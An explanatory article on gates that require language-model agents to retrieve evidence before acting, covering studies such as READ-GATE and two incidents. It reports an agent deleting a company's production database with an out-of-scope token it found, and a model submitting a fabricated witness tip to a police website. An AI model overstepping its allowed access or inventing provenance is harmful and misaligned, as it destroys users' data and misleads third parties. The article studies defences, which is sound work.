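# Requiring language-model agents to retrieve evidence and complete prerequisite steps before they act

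## What it means to check evidence before an agent acts

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their results until it produces a final reply. Businesses use agents to answer customers, edit software, search documents and administer databases. Most of an agent's steps are harmless. Its consequential actions are those that have effects outside the conversation or are hard to undo, such as paying a refund, deleting a record or giving a user an answer with citations. An agent can take a consequential action without first looking at anything that justifies it. For example, one agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS on a guess.

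One remedy is a gate, which is code outside the model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. Many gates allow an action only after the agent has completed a prerequisite step, such as looking up an order before refunding it or running the tests before committing code.

### The agent loop and the place of a gate

Gates are possible because a language model cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes how the model and the application around it divide the work. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments (a refund function, say, with an order number and an amount). The application runs the function and sends the output back. The model then either proposes another call or writes its final reply, which ends the loop. OpenAI documents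 the same cycle for its own models. During the loop, the application can keep a trace, the record of tool calls and results so far.

The gate runs after the agent requests a tool call and before the call executes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. Their gates read the state but never write to it, and the gates call no other model. If a gate rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a message with the reason in place of the tool's result.

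In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gates of this kind are called hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example in which the model requests a shell command that deletes a directory and everything in it. Before the command runs, Claude Code passes the tool's name and the full command to a short script. The script finds a dangerous pattern in the command and returns a denial. Claude Code then cancels the call and shows the model the reason.

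Developers often take the easier route of writing the rule into the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Claude Code loads written project instructions at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook to anyone who needs to block an action regardless of what the model decides. In test episodes designed to provoke violations, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls more than 98% of the time when it had not seen the policy. With the policy in the prompt, the rate fell to 14.77% on familiar domains and 13.16% on unfamiliar ones.

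A prompt also cannot supply facts that the agent never retrieved. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added an organisation's general rules to the prompt but withheld the facts needed to apply them to particular cases. Violations fell from 286 to 122 out of 300 risky cases. Some of the remaining violations may be disobedience, but an agent cannot reliably follow a rule without knowing which customer or document it covers. The gate can do better here because it can read the missing fact from the database.

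A check written in code is a gate only if the agent cannot skip it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the checker, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the checker.

The other alternative is to review the trace afterwards. This shows which rules were missing and works for actions that someone can reverse, but it comes too late for the rest. A 2026 article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that most companies can log what their AI systems do but cannot stop an action before it happens. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) distinguishes wrong turns, which a monitor can still correct, from points of no return, such as a sent email or a committed deletion. A gate has to act before the point of no return.

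### What a gate can require

The literature has no standard list of conditions a prerequisite should meet to pass a gate. The list below combines conditions set separately in several papers, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

1. The step took place.
2. It succeeded.
3. It concerned the same object as the action.
4. Its source counts as evidence, and the information is still current.
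5. Its content supports the action.

An example from Barke and Murali shows why a gate might need all five. An agent proposes a refund on order 4821 after successfully retrieving the order and checking the return policy. But the retrieved status of the return is "not shipped", and a refund requires "received", so the monitor blocks the payment and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. A gate that checked only whether the agent had looked up the order would have allowed the refund.

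Code can check whether a step took place by searching the trace. The simple gate in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) counts the documents a search agent has read and rejects its final answer while the count is zero. Code can also check rules about the order of several steps, although these need more formal machinery.

Checking whether a step succeeded is almost as simple, provided that the system records the outcome. In the protocol of *LEANGUARD* (2026), the runtime makes a record before it starts a tool and afterwards marks the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. The "unknown" category is useful because a payment request that times out may or may not have gone through, and a gate that treats it as failed could authorise a second payment.

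Code compares identifiers to check that the prerequisite step concerned the same object as the action. *LEANGUARD* applies this strictly to user confirmations, binding each one to the action, its arguments, the resource, the version of the underlying data and the details the user saw on the screen. Each confirmation can be used only once. A customer who agrees to one refund has therefore not agreed to a different amount, or to the same refund twice. The comparison is harder when systems use different names for the same object, because somebody has to map the names to each other.

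The fourth requirement is partly a matter of policy, because a developer decides in advance which sources count and code applies that decision. *LEANGUARD* excludes text inside tool outputs, so a sentence planted in a retrieved document saying that a manager has approved the refund does not count as evidence. Evidence can also go out of date. Barke and Murali describe a calendar agent that checks a person's availability early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, when the answer may have changed. Code can detect the change if the database numbers its revisions. Many sources have no revision numbers, a limitation that *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) acknowledges in its own scheme, which describes each piece of evidence by source, target, content, scope and context. For these sources, the designer must use judgement to choose an expiry time, even if code enforces it.

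Code most often falls short when it has to check whether the content of the evidence supports the action. It works well when the relevant fact is a field with a fixed set of values or a number, such as a return status or an amount that must not exceed the order total, but it cannot tell whether a customer's photograph shows damage or whether a cited article supports the sentence that cites it. The trace of the agent's run does not settle this either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

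Such questions need a person or another model. Anthropic's guide to hooks describes how Claude Code supports both sorts of check. A script handles fixed rules, and a single call to a model handles questions it can answer from the hook's input alone. An experimental type of hook starts a second agent that can open files and run commands before it gives a verdict.

A gate that relies on a model inherits the model's errors. *AgentPolicyForge* tested several models as external guards. PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised one, left violations in 32.52% of familiar-domain episodes, a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 5 had without a guard and with the policy in its prompt. A guard trained for the benchmark reduced the figure to 8.22%. Gates written in code also make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time. When Reddy and colleagues compared their gates' refusals with the benchmark's reference solutions,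 the rule that an agent must read a record before changing it was right in 70 of 90 cases. A rule about baggage allowances encoded the policy badly and was right in 2 of 42.

### What happens after a failed check

The most common response to a failed check is to refuse the action and return a corrective message. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, for example, the message is an instruction to read a promising passage before answering. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude typically tries another approach after a denial or reports that it could not proceed. The agent is likely to recover, but not certain to. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues ran five times, the agent kept running into the same rejection and never completed the task.

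The gate can instead fetch the evidence itself. If only an order look-up is missing, the surrounding program can run it and give the agent the result, which saves the agent a failed attempt. This works best for prerequisites that are read-only and have obvious arguments. It is less suitable for others, because a program that guesses which order the customer meant repeats the original fault of acting without evidence.

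A third response is to ask a person. Hooks in Claude Code can return "ask", which shows the user a permission prompt. In non-interactive use, they can return "defer", which Anthropic explains ends the process but preserves the tool call so that another program can collect the missing input and resume. Finally, the gate can stop the run. Barke and Murali reserve aborting, escalating and restarting for violations that no later step can repair.

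Systems differ on whether an action should proceed when the gate itself fails. The gates of Reddy and colleagues let the action through if their own code crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. Claude Code's script hooks do the same for most errors, showing a notice while the action proceeds, and only one particular exit code blocks it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial authorisation layer that denies or defers the action on any failure. This looks like the safer default for irreversible actions, but it halts everything when the gate goes down.

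### Coverage and latency

A gate should be judged by task coverage as well as by how many unsupported actions it prevents, since a gate that refused every action would prevent all the unsupported ones. Task coverage is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the gate on. Adding a gate does not always lower it. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each with the small model gpt-4o-mini, and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with four gates on, because the forbidden changes would have spoiled the final result anyway. On retail tasks, where the tools already refused invalid requests, the gates added nothing, and successes fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37, a difference that could be due to chance.

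Gate coverage is the share of consequential actions that pass through the gate at all. Fatmi has the gate issue a signed authorisation, or artifact, for each permitted action, and measures

$$\text{Coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{executions observed without a valid artifact}}{\text{total execution attempts}}$$

The result was 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 during deliberate attempts to bypass the gate. The developer measured both figures on a single machine. Read literally, 0.9987 means that 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without authorisation, yet the same paper reports that every bypass technique it lists failed. Perhaps the numerator includes attempts that the system rejected.

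The fraction can only count attempts that somebody observes, and real deployments give agents ways to act that are easy to overlook. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code hook attached to the file-editing tools does not detect changes the agent makes to a file through a shell command. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic notes that these have usually finished running by the time the application receives the call, so a gate in the application is then too late to block them.

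Latency is the time taken by the check and by the retrieval and retries it causes. The check alone can be fast. Fatmi reports a median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 9.61 milliseconds. A check by a model takes longer, and Claude Code allows up to 30 seconds by default for a single model call and 60 seconds for a checking agent. Even when the check is fast, a refusal adds at least one more round trip through the model.

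In a hypothetical example, a shop's agent receives 100 legitimate refund requests. Without a gate, it pays all 100, including 12 without first looking up the order. A gate that requires the lookup blocks those 12 payments. The agent then looks up the order and pays in 9 of those cases, and abandons the request in the other 3.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without an order look-up | 12 | 0 |
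| Legitimate requests completed (task coverage) | 100% | 97% |
| Mean added latency per request | none | 0.48 seconds |

The latency figure assumes that each of the 12 refusals adds 4 seconds, for a total of 48 seconds averaged over 100 requests. The mean is slightly misleading, since 88 customers wait no longer than before and 12 wait an extra 4 seconds. The number of payments made without a look-up falls to zero only because the gate covers every payment tool. If 3 of the 12 payments had gone through a second tool that the gate did not cover, 3 would have remained. The gate also checks only that a look-up took place, so an agent that looked up the wrong order would still pass. Because every request in the example is legitimate, the table shows all of the gate's overhead but none of the money it might save. Measuring that saving would require including requests that the shop ought to refuse.

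## Two incidents: a database deleted on a guess and a false police tip

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No gate stopped the deletion, so the case is not evidence of how well gates work, but the public record is detailed enough to examine which prerequisite would have prevented it.

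### How the agent deleted the database

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X about 30 hours later. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the disk storage that a service uses. It needed an API token, a string that authorises a program to act on a Railway account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. The agent used it to call Railway's volumeDelete function with a single command-line request, which deleted the volume holding the production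 database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Railway has confirmed the central part of this account. Its own article on the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same request. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the API ran the deletion immediately with no way to undo it. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and the nine seconds. Press reports mostly repeat his post, sometimes inaccurately. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such command, and it would change the story because it would mean somebody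 had asked for some kind of deletion.

Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost, largely because they appeared at different times. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes this stage, when the partial backup was in place but large gaps remained. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab agrees that the customer has all of its data back. He explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Crane was therefore wrong to believe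 that his newest recoverable backup was three months old, though he couldn't have known that during the outage.

### What the "confession" can establish

The most widely quoted part of the story is the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent said it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". It added that it had not checked whether several environments shared the volume's identifier and had not read Railway's documentation.

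The agent's explanation may not give the actual cause of the deletion. The agent wrote it after the event, in response to a demand for an explanation, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the call. The full trace would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened any documentation, but it would not record the guess itself. Crane's post reproduces the command and the reply but not the rest of the trace, so the assumption about staging is a likely explanation that nobody has demonstrated. A gate could refuse the deletion because the look-up was missing, whatever the agent's reason for skipping it.

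The reply also quotes one of the agent's written rules, which forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. Crane counts the deletion as a breach of both Cursor's instructions and his own project's rules, and it clearly went against their purpose, but the quoted rule, read literally, did not cover it. Enforcing that rule in code would not have helped, because a gate that checked for dangerous git commands would have let the request through.

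### Which prerequisite would have stopped the call

A gate would first have needed to detect the deletion. The agent sent a web request from a shell instead of using a purpose-built tool for managing volumes, so a gate attached to Railway's own agent tools would have missed it. A gate on the shell would have had to recognise volumeDelete inside a longer command. Railway's API is a better place for the check because any request to delete a volume has to reach it, whichever tool the agent uses.

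The quickest prerequisite would have been to look up which environments use the volume. *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a support request from the customer alfer-svg, mentions in passing that Railway's command-line program and its API can both list volumes. The gate would require a recent result that contains the volume's identifier, and would refuse the deletion if the volume was used by any environment other than the one the agent was working in. This takes one read-only request, probably less than a second, and a few more seconds if the agent has to try again after a refusal. The comparison matters as much as the look-up, because if the gate checked only that the agent had listed the volumes, the agent could have seen the word "production" and carried on.

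Railway's API cannot make this comparison alone, because it has no information that the agent's task concerned staging. A token can supply part of that information. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment, and with a token for staging alone, the API would presumably have rejected the request without any look-up. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no such limits, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane also complains that tokens are not limited by operation, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes is restricted to a job such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token for the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

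Reading the documentation would have been a weaker safeguard. Crane quotes a line from it, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", which would have warned the agent that a mistake would do serious damage. But general documentation doesn't show which environment a particular volume belongs to. It might even have encouraged the agent, since Railway describes its environments as separate. In Abdelwahab's words, they exist "so an action in one doesn't reach into another", and an agent that already took the volume for a staging volume could read that as permission. Reading the page would take little time or processing, perhaps several seconds and a few thousand extra words of text. Code can verify that the agent opened the page but can't easily verify that it drew the right conclusion.

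Requiring a person's confirmation would very probably have prevented the deletion, because Crane had not asked for it and would have had reason to refuse. He now wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as one sent by email or text message. The message would need to name the database and its environment, since someone who sees only a string of letters and digits may approve it out of habit. This prerequisite has the greatest drawbacks of the three. The agent waits for minutes, or overnight if nobody is at work, and people who receive frequent requests start approving them without reading. It would also break automated scripts. Abdelwahab points out that customers' deployment programs rely on the API to run an authenticated request without further confirmation.

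The look-up and the confirmation work well together. If the look-up shows that only staging uses the volume, the agent can delete it, but a person has to approve the deletion if production uses it. Staff would then be asked to approve a deletion only in the rare cases where a mistake could close the business for a day.

### What changed afterwards

Railway chose a different remedy, which was to delay deletions. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours before they become permanent, as deletions through the web dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays backup deletions too and will reconsider how it presents its token types.

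The delay postpones permanent deletion by two days. It is not a gate in the sense used here, because the agent still needs no evidence to request a deletion. It helps with every mistaken volume deletion, including those where the agent did a look-up and misread the result. It has two small disadvantages. First, a user may think the deletion has failed. In the support request *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon saw a volume still listed during the 48 hours, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake. Second, the delay protects only volumes, so an agent with an account-wide token can still do other damage.

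Cursor's role is less clear. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would destroy a production environment. He does not say whether PocketOS had them switched on, so it is uncertain whether a gate failed or none was active.

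### Verified and inferred facts

The look-up proposed above depends on a distinction between verified and inferred facts. A fact is verified if the agent got it from an authoritative source, such as Railway's own list of volumes. It is inferred if the agent derived it from something else, for example by reasoning that the volume must belong to staging because the agent was working in staging. Inferred facts are often true, and agents could do little without them. A verified fact can also be false if the source is out of date. An agent can be entirely confident of a fact it has never looked up, so its confidence does not show whether the fact is verified.

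Singh (2026), in *VERIFY-BEFORE-ACT SAFETY GATE FOR AI AGENTS*, bases a safety gate on this distinction. He published it in August on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where inventors publish descriptions of their inventions without peer review. Before a high-impact action runs, the gate checks whether the agent verified the critical fact or only inferred it, and confirms any inferred fact against an authoritative source. In Singh's example, an agent deletes a production server after mistaking it for a lab server, which is almost the same mistake as at PocketOS. He argues that such a gate can catch actions that pass the usual checks on permission and confidence. The PocketOS deletion fits this argument, at least for permission, because the token was valid and Railway's API accepted it.

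Singh reports that the gate caught 41 of 41 harmful actions across five models, with no false alarms and at almost no cost, and that it prevented a network outage on live hardware. These are the inventor's own results. Even if they are accurate, 41 successes leave room for a substantial rate of misses. The highest miss rate $p$ that is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

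$$(1-p)^{41} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/41} \approx 0.07$$

A gate that misses 7% of harmful actions would catch 41 in a row about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the 41 tests were independent. If Singh ran a few scenarios repeatedly with different models, there is more uncertainty about how the gate would perform in unfamiliar situations.

The claim of no false alarms is harder to assess because Singh's abstract doesn't give the number of harmless actions tested. If the gate let through 10 out of 10, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% by the same calculation. With 100 out of 100, the limit would be 3%. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for task coverage because most actions a working agent proposes are legitimate.

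Deciding which fact is critical is also a problem. Before the PocketOS deletion, a gate that checked whether the volume belonged to staging would have stopped the call. A gate that checked only whether backups existed would have allowed it, and the backups would have been deleted with the volume. A developer can choose the critical facts in advance for a short list of dangerous functions, but when an agent can send any request from a shell, the system has to identify the critical fact at the time. If it uses another model to do this, that model can overlook the same thing as the agent.

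### The false homicide tip

In the second incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia Police Department website on 18 July 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a report on 9 October. According to passages quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". It wrote that it might have information about the case, added "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street that appeared on the page. No such sighting had taken place. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

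The police corroborated Anthropic's account that the tip was submitted. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports for the Associated Press that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Claude's reason for writing it is less certain. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change as it investigates further. The police considered the incident serious because an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide.

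This is a case of fabricated provenance, meaning that the agent reported a source that does not exist, in this case a witness. The test instructions did little to prevent it. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but Anthropic acknowledges, in the report quoted by The Pulse of NH, that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". It is debatable whether a false tip counts as "destructive", so an agent could have followed most of these instructions and still sent the tip, whereas the PocketOS agent was at least under a rule whose purpose covered the deletion.

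A requirement to show a source could have stopped the tip only if the gate compared each factual statement with the material in the trace. A gate that required only that the agent read the page before filling in the form would have allowed the tip, because the agent had evidently taken the street name from the page. A gate that required a source but did not examine it would probably have failed too, since the agent could have given the police page itself. Comparing each statement with the trace would have confirmed the street but not the sighting, because nothing the agent had retrieved described one. This comparison enforces the last of the five requirements listed earlier, that the content of the evidence supports the action.

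Such a check also has to run on the agent's side, because the police cannot ask the public for documents when a genuine witness often has only a memory to offer. An agent has not been on any street in Philadelphia, so a gate could block every claim of personal observation it tries to submit, unless a user supplied the observation.

For this test, the software could have blocked every form submission to a live website, which would have been simpler to implement and more reliable than a rule that required judging evidence. The testers could then no longer have studied how the model completes real forms, although they could have built copies of the pages for that purpose. Anthropic has moved in this direction by extending a cutoff of internet access to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. The police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model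 submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) says that the company discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the testing process responsible and introduced "an additional validation mechanism" for future tests. It does not specify what the mechanism validates. By the time the company discovered the tip, it had been in the police records for 72 days. The website's spam filter, which had no information about the agent or its evidence, had kept it from the investigators.

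## Making a search agent read before it answers

In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, published in August 2026, Daeyoung Roh and Donghee Han gave an agent thousands of questions to answer from a collection of Wikipedia passages. They tested it with and without READ-GATE, the gate mentioned earlier that blocks a final answer until the agent has read something.

### The rule

The agent can take three actions. *Search* returns the identifiers of the five best-matching passages, each with a snippet of a few sentences picked for their similarity to the query. *Read* takes one identifier and returns the whole passage. *Final* submits an answer and ends the run. The agent has ten steps, and its instructions tell it to search, read, search again if something is missing, and then answer.

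Often the agent searches, gets five plausible snippets and submits an answer without opening any of the passages. READ-GATE then discards the answer, returns a message that begins "You attempted to answer before reading any evidence" and lets the run continue. The model, the search index and the original instructions stay the same.

READ-GATE enforces only the first of the five requirements listed earlier, so the agent can answer after reading any one passage, whether or not it supports the answer. Claude Code applies a comparable rule to editing files. The agent's written instructions already tell it to read before answering, but they allow an exception when a snippet contains the exact answer. READ-GATE has no exceptions, so it refuses some answers that the instructions permit.

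### Two kinds of wrong answer

An agent can answer wrongly because it never looked at the evidence or because it misunderstood it. READ-GATE can help only with the first problem, so Roh and Han wrote a program that uses the trace to tell the two apart.

A discipline failure is a wrong answer given before adequate reading. The program checks for any of three signs: the agent read nothing, the answer appears in the snippets but in no passage the agent read, or the passages it read contain fewer than 80% of the names in the question. A post-gold-read failure is a wrong answer from an agent that had read relevant evidence. "Gold" passages are those a dataset's makers marked as containing the necessary facts.

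Reading a single gold passage is enough for the second label, although the questions need facts from more than one place. For instance, to answer "Which is farther north, Steel Venom or Wicked Twister?", the agent has to locate two roller coasters. Some wrong answers therefore fit both labels, and the program's main tally counts those as discipline failures. It puts the rest into two smaller groups, one for searches that never found a gold passage and one for unclear cases.

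In a second tally, the program let the labels overlap. Of 3,807 wrong answers, 46.5% were discipline failures only, 21.4% were post-gold-read failures only, and 11.2% were both. Roh and Han conclude that the two problems are largely separate and that the first is more than twice as common. The second claim is doubtful because one of the three datasets, MuSiQue, lacked complete gold markings, so the program could not give its answers the post-gold-read label. The reported accuracies imply that MuSiQue supplied 2,085 of the wrong answers. If all the post-gold-read labels belong to the other two datasets, then about 47% of the wrong answers there were post-gold-read failures only and another 25% were both, so most came from agents that had already opened something relevant.

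Answers given without any reading are easier to interpret, because identifying them doesn't require matching names. The runs without the gate produced 980 wrong answers of this kind. In 573 of them, the name the agent gave appeared nowhere in the text that Roh and Han treated as visible to it, which suggests a guess. In 232, the name appeared in a passage that the agent had found but not opened, and in 50 the agent had not searched. These proportions depend on how much of each passage counts as visible. The main figures use the first 300 characters, and counting the whole passage instead raises the share of answers that appeared in unread text from 24% to 60%.

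### Gains at minimal reasoning effort

The main experiment used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Roh and Han ran every question under four conditions, 12,000 runs in all. Three conditions had no gate. One used the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini, and the other two used the newer gpt-5-mini at minimal and at medium reasoning effort. This setting controls how much hidden text the model generates before it acts. The fourth condition added READ-GATE to gpt-5-mini at minimal effort. A separate call to gpt-5-mini compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

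The table compares the two conditions at minimal effort. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and the token counts cover only the retrieved evidence.

| gpt-5-mini, minimal effort, without → with the gate | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79.6% → 82.8% | 64.4% → 69.7% | 34.2% → 43.6% |
| Runs that ended without a read | 21.8% → 0.3% | 26.4% → 0.3% | 65.5% → 3.8% |
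| Reads per question | 0.81 → 1.03 | 0.77 → 1.06 | 0.35 → 1.00 |
| Steps per question | 3.07 → 3.63 | 3.54 → 4.32 | 2.90 → 4.97 |
| Retrieved tokens per question | 8,227 → 9,011 | 12,721 → 14,783 | 9,711 → 14,192 |

Accuracy rose by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 percentage points. Each of these gains is very unlikely to be due to chance. They are also unlikely to come from a judge favouring its own model family, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the original judge, gpt-5-mini, on 433 of the 450 answers it re-marked. The few runs that still ended without a read probably used up their ten steps.

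The gate added a moderate amount of work on two datasets and a substantial amount on the third. The agent took 18% more steps and retrieved 10% more tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 71% more steps and 46% more tokens on MuSiQue, partly because the gate blocked some MuSiQue runs more than once. Each step is another call to the model, so latency probably grew by a similar proportion. Dollar costs fell on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA even though the agent did more work, which may reflect discounts for repeated text rather than an effect of the gate.

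Roh and Han also report much larger gains, of 14.9 to 19.9 points, on the questions that the agent would otherwise have answered without reading. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to about 73% on 215 such questions in HotpotQA, from 42.1% to 62.1% on 261 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and from 22.5% to about 37% on 617 in MuSiQue.

These are the same gains expressed as a share of fewer questions. On HotpotQA,

$$\frac{215}{1000}\times 14.9 \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

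which is the whole improvement for that dataset. The same sum gives 5.2 points for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 9.2 for MuSiQue, again almost the entire gain. So the gate hardly changed the results on questions where the agent read voluntarily, as one would expect of a rule that does nothing in those runs.

The agent's own behaviour selected this group, so the larger figures don't apply to questions in general. The selected HotpotQA questions were harder for the agent, which got 73% of them right even after reading and about 85% of the others. A different model would skip reading on different questions, and one that always reads would have no such group. The group also seems to leave out the runs where the gate failed. According to the table, 218, 264 and 655 runs ended without the agent reading when the gate was off. These totals are 3, 3 and 38 more than the groups contain, and exactly that many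 runs still ended that way with the gate on.

### Costs at medium effort

Roh and Han found that the gate did not improve accuracy when gpt-5-mini reasoned for longer, though they tested only 100 questions per dataset. Accuracy stayed at 95% on HotpotQA but fell from 90% to 83% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 74% to 70% on MuSiQue. The average number of steps rose from 3.92 to 4.25, from 5.08 to 6.10 and from 6.90 to 7.44, respectively.

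On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that hit the ten-step limit rose from 15% to 35%. The gate turned eight correct answers into failures, and in all eight the agent ran out of steps and gave a partial answer or none. The net loss was seven, so the gate must also have fixed one wrong answer. An eight-to-one split would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the gate made no difference, so the harm is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 4-point loss on MuSiQue could easily be chance.

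The result was poor partly because the gate had few errors left to fix. At medium effort without the gate, only 22 of the 1,000 2WikiMultiHopQA answers were both wrong and given without reading, against 154 at minimal effort. READ-GATE interrupts unread answers whether they are right or wrong, and because so few were wrong, most of the answers it refused were probably correct.

Roh and Han conclude that the gate helps most where discipline failures are common. This makes sense, but the evidence is thinner than for the main result: six combinations of dataset and effort, plus seven tests with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on 200 questions each. The smallest Qwen model had discipline failures on 51% of HotpotQA questions, yet its accuracy fell 2 points with the gate on. Only one of the seven changes in accuracy, a 6-point gain on MuSiQue, was larger than chance would easily explain.

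A developer can easily check whether the gate would ever trigger by counting in the logs how often the agent answers without reading. This requires no reference answers, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's answers without reading are wrong, so a small test with known answers is still worth running before turning the gate on.

The step limit is a separate problem, which other researchers have addressed with gates that make an agent stop searching. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, stop the search when the agent's queries become repetitive and the results contain little new text. The agent must then answer from what it has. This reduced token use by up to 39% without lowering accuracy. The gate in Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, forces an answer after five consecutive search results that the agent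 itself has judged useless. Without the gate, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered at that point on 1 of 284 questions. When forced to answer, it was right on 114. A developer could combine such a gate with READ-GATE, so that an agent has to read something but cannot use all its steps on reading.

### How much of the gap to medium effort does the gate close?

READ-GATE at minimal effort is presumably cheaper than medium effort, so it matters how far the gate can substitute for the extra effort. Roh and Han state that it closes 20–24% of the gap in accuracy between the two settings. However, their calculation takes the minimal-effort results from 1,000 questions per dataset and the medium-effort target from only the 100 questions used to test the gate at that setting. Those 100 questions were easier than average. Medium effort without the gate scored 95%, 90% and 74% on them, compared with 90.8%, 88.8%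 and 67.1% on all 1,000.

For HotpotQA, the published figure and the one for the full sample are

$$\frac{82.8-79.6}{95.0-79.6}\approx 21\%, \qquad \frac{82.8-79.6}{90.8-79.6}\approx 29\%$$

The same correction raises the share of the gap closed by the gate from 21% to 22% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 24% to 29% on MuSiQue. The corrected range is therefore about 22–29%, slightly higher than the published one. With or without the correction, more than two thirds of medium effort's advantage remains, so medium effort is a better choice than the gate for anyone who can use it.

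### Asking the agent to read, or giving it the text

A firmer instruction did less well than the gate on all three datasets. Roh and Han removed the exception for snippets from the prompt and told the agent never to answer before a successful read. The share of answers given without a successful read fell only from 21.8% to 12.4% on HotpotQA, from 26.4% to 20.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 65.5% to 48.1% on MuSiQue. Accuracy changed by 0, −2.8 and +3.2 points respectively. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in written rules for ending a search. When they put their five-useless-results rule into the prompt, two of four open models followed it partly, and the other two answered early regardless of how they had judged the results.

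Roh and Han also tested whether giving the agent the text, which saves it a step, works as well as making it ask. When the agent tried to answer before reading, the program no longer refused but added the full text of the top search result to the conversation as a user message. Accuracy changed by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue, worse than with the gate in every case.

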